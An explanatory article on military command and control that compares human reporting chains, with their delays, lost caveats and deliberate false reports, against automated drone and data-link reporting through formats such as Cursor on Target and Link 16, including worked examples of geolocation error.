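# Human reporting chains and automated machine-to-machine data in military command and control

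## What reports, data links and the shared operational picture are

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that carry it out. Most commanders see very little of a battle themselves, so they need information from others about where their own units are, what the enemy is doing and how much fuel is left. For most of military history, this information came from people who saw something, wrote it down or spoke it, and passed it up through one headquarters after another. Drones, vehicles and weapons can now send their own positions, detections and status directly to a shared digital map. Armies use both methods at once, often for the same map, and a symbol on the screen does not always show whether its information came from a person or a machine.

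### Command, control and the levels between

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at a US Army laboratory, defines command as making decisions and ordering action. It defines control as monitoring and influencing what follows, through direction, feedback and communications. Reports are mostly feedback. A commander can order a battalion across a river without reports, but won't know whether it got there.

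An echelon is a level of command. On land, the usual echelons from lowest to highest are company, battalion, brigade, division and corps. The U.S. Army's dictionary of military terms defines a company as two or more platoons with a headquarters, and a brigade combat team as a brigade headquarters with at least two manoeuvre battalions and their support. A brigade commander therefore commands dozens of platoons, any of which may have something to report at any time. No one person could listen to them all, which is one reason a headquarters has a staff. These officers and soldiers handle intelligence, operations, supply and other functions, keep the map up to date, and summarise reports before passing them on.

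The reporting chain is the series of people and headquarters through which a report travels. It mostly follows the chain of command, though a call for artillery fire, for example, often goes over its own radio net. Not all information needs to reach the top. Under mission command, a superior states the intent and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it, so the superior can ask for less information. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces this approach to Prussian reformers who noticed that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Commanders also list the information they consider critical to their decisions so that the staff knows what to send up at once.

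### The main kinds of report

The U.S. Army (2007) published a manual with more than a hundred report and message formats, from bridge reports to cemetery status. Five kinds matter most here.

A contact report tells the headquarters that a unit has met or seen the enemy. The fuller American version is the spot report, whose contents soldiers remember by the acronym SALUTE (size, activity, location, unit, time, equipment). A situation report is broader and usually regular. Army Study Guide's *Report and Message Formats*, which carries a copy of the formats, gives its purpose as telling commanders about a unit's plans, readiness and operational situation. A logistics status report covers supplies such as fuel and ammunition. A casualty report covers people lost to the unit, which in military usage includes the missing and the ill as well as the dead and injured. A damage assessment describes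 what an attack did to its target.

Some of these reports describe the enemy, and others describe the unit that sends them. The difference matters when machines do the reporting, because a vehicle can measure its own fuel, but a machine has to interpret sensor data to report an enemy tank.

Reports sent by voice follow a rigid procedure because, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Reconnaissance Reports Guide*, standard formats simplify and speed the flow of accurate reports. The sender fills in a template and reads it over the radio, normally giving only the number and contents of each line. The receiver knows the message type and so can write the contents into the same form. Times are given in the order day, hour, minute and time zone. Locations are normally six-digit grid references, which identify a square 100 metres on a side. The last line is an authentication code, which the receiver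 can use to check that the sender is genuine. The sender can also ask the receiver to read lines back.

Software can partly replace voice reporting, but the US Army manual expected even modernised units to keep needing it, because enemies attack networks, equipment breaks and systems turn out to be incompatible. The list of formats includes a track report, so a soldier can read out the kind of information that a data link would normally carry. Soldiers still learn the skill, and *SMCT* (Anderson, 2026), a US Army training video from April 2026, demonstrates how to send a spot report as one of their common tasks.

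### The picture and what feeds it

The common operational picture is the map of friendly, enemy and other objects that several headquarters share. The U.S. Army's dictionary gives two definitions, which differ on how much of the picture must be shared. The joint definition, which applies across the US services, calls for a "single identical display". The Army's own calls for a display tailored to each user's requirements and based on common data. The Army version describes modern software better, because in practice an artillery officer and a supply officer want different things on their screens and only need the underlying data to be the same.

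According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), a since-replaced instruction from the most senior US military staff, the baseline shared operational picture may include the positions and movements of hostile, neutral and friendly forces, overlays such as unit boundaries and battle plans, and supporting information on logistics, weather and intelligence. The instruction distinguishes this picture from a purely tactical display, which shows only where things are now.

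A track is a system's running estimate of the position, movement and identity of one object, such as an aircraft, ship, missile or radio emitter. The system builds this estimate from repeated detections. When several sensors or reports describe the same object, fusion combines their data into one estimate, so the map shows one ship instead of three.

A data link is a radio network that carries formatted messages between military systems. The main NATO example is Link 16. According to Armada International, a defence trade magazine, its messages contain participants' own locations and identities, the status of their equipment, the tracks they can see, and commands. A message that looks entirely automated may still report something a person saw. The guidebook *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* names visual observation as a source alongside radar, sonar and self-reporting.

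In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio sends an aircraft a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's equipment sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because its equipment may be broken or switched off.

Friendly-force tracking is simpler. A device on a vehicle or a soldier works out its own position, usually from satellite navigation, and sends it at intervals. Everyone with access to the network then sees the unit move on the map without anyone in the unit having to report its position.

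US forces have come to depend heavily on the shared operational picture. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* (2024) for the Global Command and Control System-Joint, the software behind the worldwide US picture, requires critical sites to keep the system available 99.8 percent of the time, which allows about seventeen and a half hours of outage a year. The policy also counts lost tracks and added delay as outages if they compromise the picture.

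### One vehicle, two routes

A scout who sees an armoured vehicle stop at a crossroads must first judge whether it is worth reporting. If it is, the scout works out the grid reference, fills in a spot report and reads it over the radio to the company command post, where an operator writes it down. The company commander may compare the report with what other platoons have seen before calling battalion. At battalion, an intelligence soldier plots the vehicle on a paper map or in the command system, and someone decides whether brigade needs to know. Each handover takes time and can introduce an error, but it also gives somebody the chance to ask the scout a question.

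When a drone flies over the same crossroads, its camera picks up the vehicle. Navigation equipment supplies the drone's position and height, other instruments supply the camera's direction, and software uses these to calculate the vehicle's location on the ground. The software puts this location in a message with the time and a provisional label such as "armoured vehicle", and the radio sends it. The receiving system compares the detection with the tracks it already holds and, if none matches, opens a new one. The symbol can then appear at company, battalion and brigade within moments of each other, without anyone relaying the report. If the vehicle drives off, the drone's next message moves the symbol, whereas a scout would have to make another call.

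If the scout and the drone both report the same vehicle at the crossroads, the map may show two until a person or a program identifies the duplicate.

Machine data also takes an indirect route, at least at the higher levels. In the system the Joint Chiefs of Staff described in 2008, data went first to correlation sites, which consolidated it, managed the tracks and forwarded their local picture to a fusion centre. The fusion centre helped to build the picture for a whole theatre. The correlation sites filtered what they shared. Machine data therefore had its own reporting chain, with people managing tracks along the way.

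### Three degrees of automation

"Automated reporting" can mean very different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

In the least automated form, a person types the data once and software distributes it. A scout who sees a vehicle enters the sighting on a tablet, and every headquarters sees it without anyone relaying or retyping it. The scout still decides what the object is, where it is and whether to report it.

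At the next level of automation, software proposes labels for a person to approve. It marks a shape in the drone's video as a probable armoured vehicle, and an analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the label before it goes on the map. This check is called human validation. Its value depends on how much time the analyst has for each label. Someone who clears hundreds an hour may be approving them without properly checking them.

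At the far end, the machine publishes data without human involvement. Parts of this are old. A tracker that broadcasts its own vehicle's position works this way. In a 2008 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already told commands to include air tracks generated by sensors, such as those of Patriot missile batteries and AWACS radar aircraft. None of that requires artificial intelligence. Letting software identify objects in images and publish the results is a bigger step, because the software can measure an object's position correctly and still misidentify it.

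The arrangements differ in who can stop a false symbol before it reaches the map. When an observer types the data, the observer can stop it, and when the machine only proposes a symbol, the reviewer can. When the machine publishes by itself, nobody can stop the symbol beforehand, though somebody may delete it later.

One map usually combines automated data with manual entries. The instruction says that not all of the picture comes from automated sources, and gives situation reports and spoken updates as examples of what people still had to enter by hand. It also let commanders limit manual entries to the most significant items, so an object might be missing from the map because it was not there or because nobody thought it significant enough to enter.

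A system that only draws symbols on a map is also not an autonomous weapon under the usual US test, which is whether it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says that an AI system that turns sensor data into a shared picture does not recommend or decide on a course of action, but does influence the people who do. It rightly adds that the same is true of any information a person weighs. This applies to the scout's radio call as much as to the drone, although the scout can answer a follow-up question.

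### A short history of the digital systems

Aircraft move too fast for a relay of voice reports to keep up, so air operations adopted data links early. The Defense Post, a trade outlet, dates the first version of Link 16 to the 1970s and 1980s and says the network later spread from aircraft to ships, ground units and air-defence systems. *Robots are Dumb*, a Substack history by bowoftheseus, is a useful guide to the US Army's own systems, though its dates are best treated as approximate. Its author also has a stake in the story, because the author's company, CX2, is taking part in exercises for the Army's newest system. The history starts with TACFIRE, a computer system for artillery that originated in the 1960s. Before then, observers called in targets and soldiers worked out the firing data by hand. Separate systems for artillery, manoeuvre and intelligence followed. The artillery system,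 AFATDS, was meant to serve every level from corps down to the platoon fire direction centre, according to the glossary of the LT2 Portal, a US military training site. Blue Force Tracker then showed friendly units on the map in near real time.

Future Combat Systems, begun in the early 2000s, was supposed to join sensors, vehicles, weapons and unmanned machines in a single network. The Army cancelled it in 2009 after spending $18 billion, by the Substack author's figure. The author blames the attempt to specify everything in advance and deliver it as one finished product. Two later systems come up repeatedly below. DELTA is Ukraine's battlefield management system, with modules for drone video (Vezha) and drone missions (Mission Control). Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's programme to replace its separate command systems with applications that all work on shared data.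 bowoftheseus argues that the Army now has no choice, because thousands of drones will produce data faster than people can reconcile it by hand. As a company in this business, it has a commercial interest in that argument, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had no such interest, warned in 2008 that manual input could overburden the cells that did the reporting.

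## What a human reporting chain adds, delays and distorts

A report passes through many people on its way from a platoon to a corps, and most of them change it a little. Some improve it. For example, an intelligence officer who knows that a friendly tank company is in a certain wood can stop a report of enemy tanks there before anyone fires on the company. Others leave out the doubts of the soldier who was there, or make the news sound better than it was.

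### From the treeline to the briefing

Suppose a scout hears engines at dusk and makes out three large shapes behind a treeline. They are probably tanks, though they could be troop carriers.

A scout on the spot can notice things that the report form has no field for, such as villagers starting to leave, or remember that a wood was empty the day before. But the scout is also tired, perhaps frightened, and can see only what is visible from one position. Fear and bad light can lead a scout to report ten vehicles when there are three.

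The scout then decides whether to call. This choice keeps reports of every passing lorry off the company's radio, but if the scout stays silent, nobody higher up can recover the sighting or know that there was one. The effort of reporting also affects the choice. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College study of dishonest reporting, quotes a senior officer who said that people left contacts with the enemy unreported because each one required a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account of the event. People who find faults in equipment may also not report them, as happened on the cruiser USS Gettysburg.

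The scout has to put the sighting into words to make the call. The standard SALUTE format requires a number, a place and a time, which helps because frightened people leave things out. But none of its six headings covers how sure the scout is. The scout has to add "probably" in a remark, which a hurried operator can easily leave out.

Relaying gets the report to people the scout's radio can't reach. But if someone miscopies one digit of the grid reference, the tanks' reported position can shift by anything from 100 metres to tens of kilometres, depending on the digit.

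The company commander can check the report against other platoons' sightings and the planned positions of friendly vehicles, or ask the scout about the shape of the turrets. A second, independent sighting makes the report much stronger. But if the scout told both the company and an artillery observer, battalion may receive two reports of three tanks and treat them as independent, although both rest on the same scout's guess.

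Battalion staff may condense forty scout reports into one sentence, such as "enemy armour is gathering in the north". The sentence describes a pattern that no single scout could have seen, but the brigade staff who read it can't tell how many sightings it is based on.

Finally, an intelligence officer briefs the commander, explains what the sighting might mean and takes questions. The commander knows this officer, has seen how earlier predictions turned out, and can hold the officer responsible for the judgement. But the scout is not there to answer questions. The officer has perhaps ten minutes to cover everything, and may sense what the commander hopes to hear.

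### How delay and lost doubt add up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report goes through five handoffs of four minutes each, including the wait until somebody picks it up. The report is then 20 minutes old when it reaches the top. Vehicles driving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be 10 kilometres from where they were reported.

More frequent reports wouldn't shorten the delay. Even if a new one arrived every two minutes, it would still describe the situation 20 minutes earlier. But the company commander, only one handoff from the scout, gets the news after four minutes, which is a practical argument for letting that commander decide what to do about the tanks.

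Suppose each person who handles the report is fairly careful and passes on the word "probably" 90 percent of the time. The chance that it survives all five handoffs is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, the top headquarters hears "three tanks" as a fact. If adding a confidence line to the form raised the chance at each handoff to 98 percent, the doubt would reach the top about 90 percent of the time.

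The calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent and equally careful, and real ones are neither. A worried battalion commander will repeat a caveat with emphasis, while a caveat that seems dull may be dropped the first time the report is radioed on. The calculation still shows why a long chain can make a report sound more certain without anyone intending it.

### Reports that satisfy the form

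People also change reports on purpose. Wong and Gerras cite a 2002 War College study that found company commanders in the US Army had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Nobody could do all of it, and few officers felt able to admit that, so some reports of completed training had to be false.

To find out how officers coped, Wong and Gerras talked to scores of them, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Some first insisted that they had never filed a false report. After about twenty minutes, officers usually began to hint at false reporting, and then gave examples. One captain had reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move.

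Much of this is administrative paperwork, but some of it concerns combat. Another captain had to produce so many storyboards that they started reusing old ones whenever a new incident looked similar. Some companies returned fire on enemy mortars or artillery without an accurate location for the target, and people in the battalion who knew kept quiet.

The chain's deadlines could also make reports inaccurate. One brigade commander had to hand in a situation report on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies wrote theirs on Wednesday, which meant describing events that had not happened yet. Everyone involved, including the battalion commander, knew that the company reports were inaccurate.

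The clearest case of a target distorting reports comes from American units' ratings of the foreign forces they worked with overseas. A colonel said the ratings dropped to red when a new American unit arrived and rose to green when it was ready to leave. Wong and Gerras conclude that the ratings depended more on how far the Americans were into their deployment than on what the partner force could do. Units had an incentive to start low and finish high, because it gave them progress to show for their tour. A headquarters that read only one tour's reports would have seen steady progress, without knowing that each tour reported the same gains.

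Small exaggerations also compound as a report moves up the chain. In another invented example, a platoon destroys ten vehicles, and each of five headquarters gives its people the benefit of the doubt and raises the count by 10 percent, so the commander at the top is told of about sixteen.

Wong and Gerras can't say how common false reporting was, because they held discussions rather than running a survey, and they chose which remarks to print. Their evidence is good for showing how false reports come about. They also asked the people who received the reports, officers on the Army staff in the Pentagon, who said they knew the data was wrong and discounted it. That limits the damage, but it is unfair to honest units, whose reports are discounted just as much.

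One of their explanations, which draws on research in behavioural ethics, is that people lie more easily when there is more distance between them and the lie. An officer who would hate to tell a superior face to face that training had taken place, when it hadn't, may be fairly comfortable ticking a box. If this is right, moving human reports from the radio to a tablet could make them faster but less honest.

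### Towns captured on paper

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, some false claims have been about the capture or encirclement of whole towns. In September 2026 Vladimir Putin said that Russian troops had captured Sviatohirsk, a small city in the north of the Donetsk region. *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that days later Ukraine released footage from inside the city that showed it firmly under Ukrainian control. The previous autumn Moscow claimed that it had encircled Pokrovsk. Analysts at Re:Russia reviewed front-line reports and found no encirclement, and even Russian war correspondents disputed the claim.

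Rob Lee, a military analyst whom Kirichenko quotes, says Russian commanders at all levels lie to keep their posts because they are given objectives and deadlines they can't meet. He says their maps show Russian troops 10 to 15 kilometres further forward than they are. *Putin odznaczył generała za zdobycie miasta, w którym ten nigdy nie był* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, puts the territory that Russia has captured only on its maps at more than 5,000 square kilometres.

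A commander can file a false report about a real event. 24 Канал's *Російські воєнкори обурені брехнею командування про фронт, яку Путін потім переказує США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a Russian military blogger who says Russian forces present limited assaults and reconnaissance as the capture of whole settlements. Soldiers may have entered the village, so the report is false only in claiming that they captured it.

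These reports then affect the next decision. Kirichenko writes that commanders send more resources to ground they have already claimed, or order soldiers forward to hold up a flag for a photograph, and Lee says that units doing so have suffered heavy losses. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, connected such "pretty reports" with Ukrainian gains near Lyman in September 2026. *«Красиві звіти» коштують росіянам території* (2026) relays its assessment that the Russian command had a distorted picture and didn't react in time to a threat on its northern flank.

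It is harder to say how far up the deception goes. A false public statement doesn't prove that the speaker received a false report. The Atlantic Council, another US think tank, says Putin's misleading claims seem to be aimed mainly at persuading Western leaders that supporting Ukraine is futile. One of the bloggers in the Lyman assessment said that the senior Russian command already knew the real situation. But CIA director John Ratcliffe says Putin himself is getting misleading assessments (Lister, 2026, *Putin misled about battlefield situation, says CIA director*).

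There is better evidence of lying to superiors at lower levels of command. In December 2026 Lee said the Russian command had recently removed a regiment's commander, reportedly for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances that had never happened. The Institute for the Study of War and NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) both repeated the story with an "if true". If it is true, at least one commander faked evidence of success, and the superiors cared enough about the truth to act.

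Public evidence about the Ukrainian side is thinner. Oleh Apostol, who commands Ukraine's air assault forces, told journalists in November 2026 that honest reporting depends largely on how superiors react to bad news, according to 24 Канал's *Все зависит от реакции начальника* (2026). He said commanders must be able to report a lost position without fearing a disproportionate response. His remarks implicitly acknowledge the problem, but they don't document a specific false report.

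It is also hard to reconcile with what Ukraine's then commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky, had said in the summer. In *Ukraine's Top Commander Says Moscow Inflates Battlefield Gains* (Osmanqizi, 2026), he contrasts Russia's distorted reports with Kyiv's ability to follow the battlefield in real time, though he was describing his own side during a war. Live video can expose a false report about a position only if a camera covers that position.

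### Sending someone to look

Commanders have long known that the reports they receive might be wrong, and many have sent somebody they trusted to go and see. In *Command in War*, the military historian Martin van Creveld calls this the directed telescope. The commander still receives the normal reports but can also send an observer to check on any part of the army, or on the enemy. The observer reports directly to the commander, bypassing the headquarters in between.

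Griffin (1985), in *The Directed Telescope*, a study for the US Army's staff college, traces the practice of sending aides to gather information for a commander, from Alexander the Great to after the Second World War. The best example is Napoleon, who relied on routine reports but often found them short on detail. They also tended to leave out leadership and morale, and were sometimes biased when they covered them. So he sent aides, and told one to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, supply trains, stores and hospitals, and the rumours going around. The aides had to understand what Napoleon was trying to do, tell important facts from trivial ones, and get on with generals who outranked them.

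Griffin's claim that the method was proven in "war after war" is too strong for the evidence, because the choice of cases depended on which sources the college happened to have, and many of the cases concern famous and successful commanders. The study explains well how the method worked, but it can't show that commanders who used it won more often than those who didn't.

A drone feed does part of an aide's work, and does it faster. If a battalion says it holds a village, the brigade commander can send a drone to look within minutes, while Napoleon's aide might have needed a day on horseback. The feed can show whose vehicles are in the main street, but not whether the defenders have slept, whether they trust their captain or what rumours they have heard. This was the information Napoleon found missing from his reports.

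The observer's independence matters just as much. An aide was useful because he answered to the commander and not to the unit he was inspecting. If the battalion under suspicion flies the drone and chooses the footage, the video is another report from that battalion, and the Russian case suggests that it can be faked. Automatic readings of a vehicle's position or fuel are harder to embellish because nobody has to word them. But people still decide where to point the sensors, and rewards such as Ukraine's points scheme for drone units can influence those decisions.

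Replying to Ratcliffe, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Putin gets information about the front directly from assault troops, according to 24 Канал's *Спілкується зі штурмовиками* (2026). That would make the troops his directed telescope. Their value again depends on who picks them and whether they feel free to give a president bad news. If their generals pick them, Putin may still hear the generals' version.

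Direct feeds also tempt commanders to micromanage. Napoleon was mostly spared this temptation because he had only a handful of aides and had to choose where to look. A commander with live video from every company can watch them all and start giving orders to each. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* criticises a style of warfare built on this "god's-eye view", and compares it to controlling the temperature of every room in a building from the penthouse. Subordinates who know the general is watching may also start to wait for instructions, which defeats the purpose of mission command.

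### What the repetition is for

McDowell and colleagues argue that handoffs can be useful despite the delay and distortion they add. In their view, habits such as repeating information, giving it in several forms, discussing it as a group and rewording it evolved because they help commanders and staffs under stress. The habits give them enough understanding of the situation, and enough trust in each other, to keep working towards the same goal. New technology often replaces these habits.

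In the scout's case, an officer who has to restate the report could find out which part he or she didn't understand. If the company commander repeats "three tanks moving north" and the scout answers that they are standing still, correcting the mistake is worth the extra minute. After a few weeks of such calls, the company would also know which scouts exaggerate.

A reporting chain can also filter out false reports. If five people handle a false report and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing the error, the chance that it gets past all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chain stops about two false reports in three. But this holds only if each person has something new to check the report against, such as a neighbour's sighting, the plan of friendly movements or a memory of the day before. If the last four see only the first person's text, they will probably pass it on, and close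 to 80 percent of false reports will reach the top. A handoff can therefore be worth the four minutes it takes if the recipient knows something earlier handlers didn't, but a recipient who only retypes the message adds the same delay and catches almost nothing.

McDowell and colleagues argue their case without running an experiment or comparing staffs that repeat and reformulate with staffs that simply share a screen. They want to change the old chain, and they imagine commanders and staffs using AI planning tools to explore options and see the likely results. They expect this to build common understanding quickly, perhaps better than some of the older habits did. They illustrate the idea with accounts from fictional soldiers.

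A shared understanding between sender and receiver doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Wong and Gerras asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, one Pentagon staff officer said yes and admitted doing the same when serving at a lower level. Both sides understood each other well but kept using figures they didn't believe.

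## How an unmanned system reports itself: from sensor reading to message

Nobody has to retype a drone's message, which removes much of the delay in a human reporting chain. But software still transforms the data several times between the camera and the map, and each step relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

### From the camera to the ground

Suppose a small drone is flying 500 metres above flat farmland with an armoured vehicle in view. The drone first needs its own position. A satellite receiver supplies it, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, track the drone's movement between satellite fixes. This works only if the satellite signal is genuine and isn't lost for long. Without the signal, inertial errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the computed position is 18 metres off after one minute and 72 metres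 off after two.

The drone must also measure where its camera is pointing. Some instruments measure the camera's angles relative to the airframe, and others measure the airframe's heading, pitch and roll. Esri, which makes mapping software, lists all of these among the values needed to work out which patch of ground a video frame covers, along with the time, the camera's position and altitude, and the width of its view. The calculation assumes that every value comes from the same instant. If the camera is turning at 20 degrees a second and its angles are a twentieth of a second out of date, the direction is wrong by one degree. Time stamps help with this, and they are compulsory in this kind of video, according to Geospatial Intelligence Forum's *Standards for Motion*.

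These values travel with the video as metadata, usually in the ST 0601 format. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Interoperability Profile (USIP) 1* (2008) listed an early version among its mandatory drone standards. Each metadata packet must begin with the time and end with a checksum, as ImpleoTV's *UAS LDS Packet example* explains. The checksum lets the receiver detect data damaged on the way, but not a camera angle that was already wrong when the drone sent it. The format also has fields for the drone's remaining fuel, call sign and weapon load, so a drone can report on itself in the same stream as its video.

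The basic metadata gives the location of the centre of the frame but doesn't identify what is there. A person or a program has to detect the vehicle and, if it isn't in the centre, work out its direction from where the camera is pointing and where the vehicle appears in the frame. Software then extends a line from the camera in that direction until it meets the ground, using ground heights from a terrain map or assuming that the land is flat.

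### How far off the location can be

On flat ground, the size of the error follows from school trigonometry. Let h be the drone's height and θ the camera's depression angle, meaning how far below the horizontal it points. The horizontal distance to the vehicle is:

x = h / tan θ

Differentiating gives the change in distance for a small change in angle:

dx/dθ = −h / sin² θ

An angular error of δ radians therefore shifts the computed location towards or away from the drone by about hδ / sin² θ. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so at a height of 500 metres a one-degree error shifts the location by 8.7 metres if the camera points straight down, about 35 metres when θ is 30 degrees, and about 290 metres when θ is 10 degrees.

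The formula is an approximation for small errors. At 10 degrees, the exact error is 321 metres too far if the measured angle is one degree too shallow, and 263 metres too near if it is one degree too steep. A one-degree error in the camera's heading shifts the location sideways by only about 15 metres at 30 degrees and 50 metres at 10. At shallow angles, the vehicle could therefore be anywhere in a long, narrow strip pointing away from the drone.

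Hills add another error. If the ground under the vehicle is 10 metres higher than the software assumes, the computed location is 17 metres too far away when the sensor points 30 degrees below horizontal, and 57 metres too far when it points 10 degrees below.

Measuring the distance with a laser rangefinder greatly reduces this error. ST 0601 has a field for slant range, the straight-line distance from the camera to the target, according to a list published by WestRidge Systems. If a laser measures this distance as r, then x = r cos θ, and an angular error of δ shifts the location by only r sin θ × δ, which equals hδ. That is 8.7 metres at any angle, plus whatever error the laser adds. The same drone at the same height can therefore place a vehicle to within about 10 metres or miss it by almost 300, and both locations look equally accurate on a map that doesn't show the error.

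### Inside a Cursor on Target message

The drone or its ground station then has to put the result in a form other systems can read. One open format for this is Cursor on Target, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target*, by the format's inventor, Butler (2005), says the idea came in June 2002 and was given $20,000 and thirty days for a prototype, and that the name came from a general's speech. The format mainly describes what something is, where it is and when, because Butler saw that very different military systems all exchanged those three things.

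Cursor on Target has only 12 required fields, and Butler estimated that a good developer could add basic support for it in about 12 hours. By comparison, the Link 16 specification already ran to 7,000 pages, and nobody had implemented all of it. By 2005, more than a hundred systems could use Cursor on Target.

Here is an invented message about the armoured vehicle, seen at a depression angle of 30 degrees without a laser.

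| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 2.0 | Version of the format |
| uid | DRONE7.0042 | Identifier of the object |
| type | a-s-G-E-V-A | Physical object, suspect, ground, equipment, vehicle, armoured |
| time | 2026-11-03, 09:14:20 UTC | When the system generated the message |
| start | 2026-11-03, 09:14:20 UTC | When the information becomes valid |
| stale | 2026-11-03, 09:15:20 UTC | When it stops being valid |
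| how | m-p | A machine passed on the coordinates |
| lat, lon | 52.1034, 5.4821 | Latitude and longitude in degrees |
| hae | 60 | Height in metres above a standard model of the Earth |
| ce | 39 | Radius in metres: 35 for location error, 4 for the vehicle |
| le | 10 | Vertical allowance in metres, above and below |

The identifier belongs to the vehicle, so later messages about that vehicle should reuse it. Receivers then move the existing symbol instead of drawing another. A second drone may give the same vehicle a different identifier, and the map then shows the vehicle twice.

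The type runs from general to specific, so a receiver that doesn't recognise the last letters can still read the first three and show a suspect ground object. Butler preferred this to a numbered list of types because a receiver with an older list couldn't interpret a number missing from it.

The format needs three separate times because information can describe a period other than the present. Butler compares this to calling at 8:00 to reserve a conference room from 9:00 to 10:00. For the vehicle, the stale time is a guess about how long the sighting will be useful. Sixty seconds may be far too long for a vehicle on a road and too short for one that has broken down. Receivers treat the message with the latest time as current, which assumes the clocks roughly agree. If the drone's clock runs two minutes fast, its old report can override a newer one from a system with a correct clock.

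The "how" field separates human from machine data, with codes for coordinates that a person estimated, retyped or pasted, and for satellite, fused and simulated positions. *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide* (Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues, 2009) describes the field as a hint about how the coordinates were generated. It doesn't cover how the vehicle was identified, so "m-p" would be correct whether an analyst studied the vehicle for ten minutes or software labelled it in a fraction of a second. The guide lists the field as required but omits it from its own sample message, which suggests that a developer could easily forget it.

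Butler called coordinates "nearly useless" without an estimate of their error, but many developers didn't know how accurate their systems were and took offence at being asked. They could enter 9999999 metres, a limit their coordinates were sure to fall within. The error field also combines the object's size with its location error, so a receiver can't tell whether a large value means a large object or a poorly known location. And because the base message describes a circle, the long, narrow strip from a shallow camera angle becomes a circle nearly 600 metres across, which mostly covers ground where the vehicle is unlikely to be. An optional extension can describe other shapes.

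The base message deliberately has no field for who sent it, because people who asked for one usually wanted to infer something else from it. If they wanted to know whether a special forces team had a laser designator, Butler thought the message should state that the team had one and that the designator worked. This is sensible for equipment that can test itself, but an officer who has learned that one team always overcounts tanks still needs to know which team sent the report.

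There is also no field for confidence in the identification. A single percentage would mislead, because confidence falls as the identification becomes more specific. Butler's example was a tree outside the office that was certainly a plant, probably an oak and perhaps a red oak. Butler proposed putting confidence in an extension if anyone needed it, but nobody had needed it by 2005. The need is greater when software labels vehicles in video, because its confidence may be high for the vehicle itself and much lower for whose it is.

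### Radio, server, symbol

Developers usually sent routine position messages by a method that doesn't confirm delivery, and kept a more reliable one for targets, distress calls and images. Unconfirmed delivery works for a friendly truck that reports every few seconds, because the next message replaces a lost one, but a brief sighting of an enemy vehicle may produce only one message.

A server receives the messages that get through and forwards them to the displays, which show the reported type as a symbol at the reported coordinates on the map. Each display may or may not draw the error circle.

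MITRE engineers ran the whole sequence during a drone flight that also tested the Defense Department's metadata rules. They wrote software that read the metadata from the video stream, generated Cursor on Target messages and displayed them on a Marine Corps command system and Google Earth. The test showed that the conversion worked, though MITRE was testing its own format. Even a correct conversion doesn't make the location more accurate than the drone's original measurement.

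### Link 16 separates the self from the other

On Link 16, a drone or any other participant uses separate types of message to report on itself and on other objects. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all the US services, lists these messages by number. J2 messages give a participant's position and identity, and J13 messages give details such as its fuel, weapons and equipment. J3 messages describe tracks of aircraft, ships, submarines, land objects and spacecraft, most of which other units have detected with their sensors.

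A J2 position comes from the object's own navigation equipment, and the encryption shows that the sender has the right keys. A J3 track comes from a sensor outside the object, and a person or program judges what the object is. An enemy aircraft sends no J2 messages, so it appears only if somebody else reports it. The manual lists the frequent self-reports among the link's most important benefits because they can prevent attacks on friendly forces. A friendly truck without a terminal lacks this protection unless another unit reports it.

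J3 tracks carry a track quality from 0 to 15. A value of 15 requires a position accurate to better than 50 feet, or about 15 metres, so the vehicle in the example wouldn't qualify. A value of 0 marks a non-real-time track entered by a unit without integrated sensors. Track quality measures only the accuracy of the position, so a track labelled hostile can have a quality of 15 and still be a friendly aircraft. If units disagree about what a track is, they can use J7 messages to report the conflict, change the identity or drop the track, according to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014).

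Participants take turns transmitting. The link divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, or 128 a second, and the network's designers allot them in advance. Unlike the older Link 11, it doesn't need a control station to call on each unit, so the other participants can still transmit if one is lost. But a unit can report only as often as its slots allow, and a network designed for twenty aircraft may have little room for two hundred drones.

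### From addressed messages to a shared data layer

With point-to-point messages, a system sends data to particular receivers, often through an interface built for that pair. Connecting every pair this way takes 45 interfaces for ten systems and 190 for twenty. In a publish-and-subscribe design, each system publishes to a shared layer and subscribes to the kinds of data it uses, so ten systems need only ten connections.

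Kristan and colleagues' message router did this on a small scale. A headquarters could subscribe to all friendly units within a rectangle on the map, and the router checked the type and coordinates of every incoming message and forwarded the matches. It also kept copies, so a headquarters that subscribed late could still receive messages that hadn't expired. The router could limit how often it sent updates, which is useful on a slow radio.

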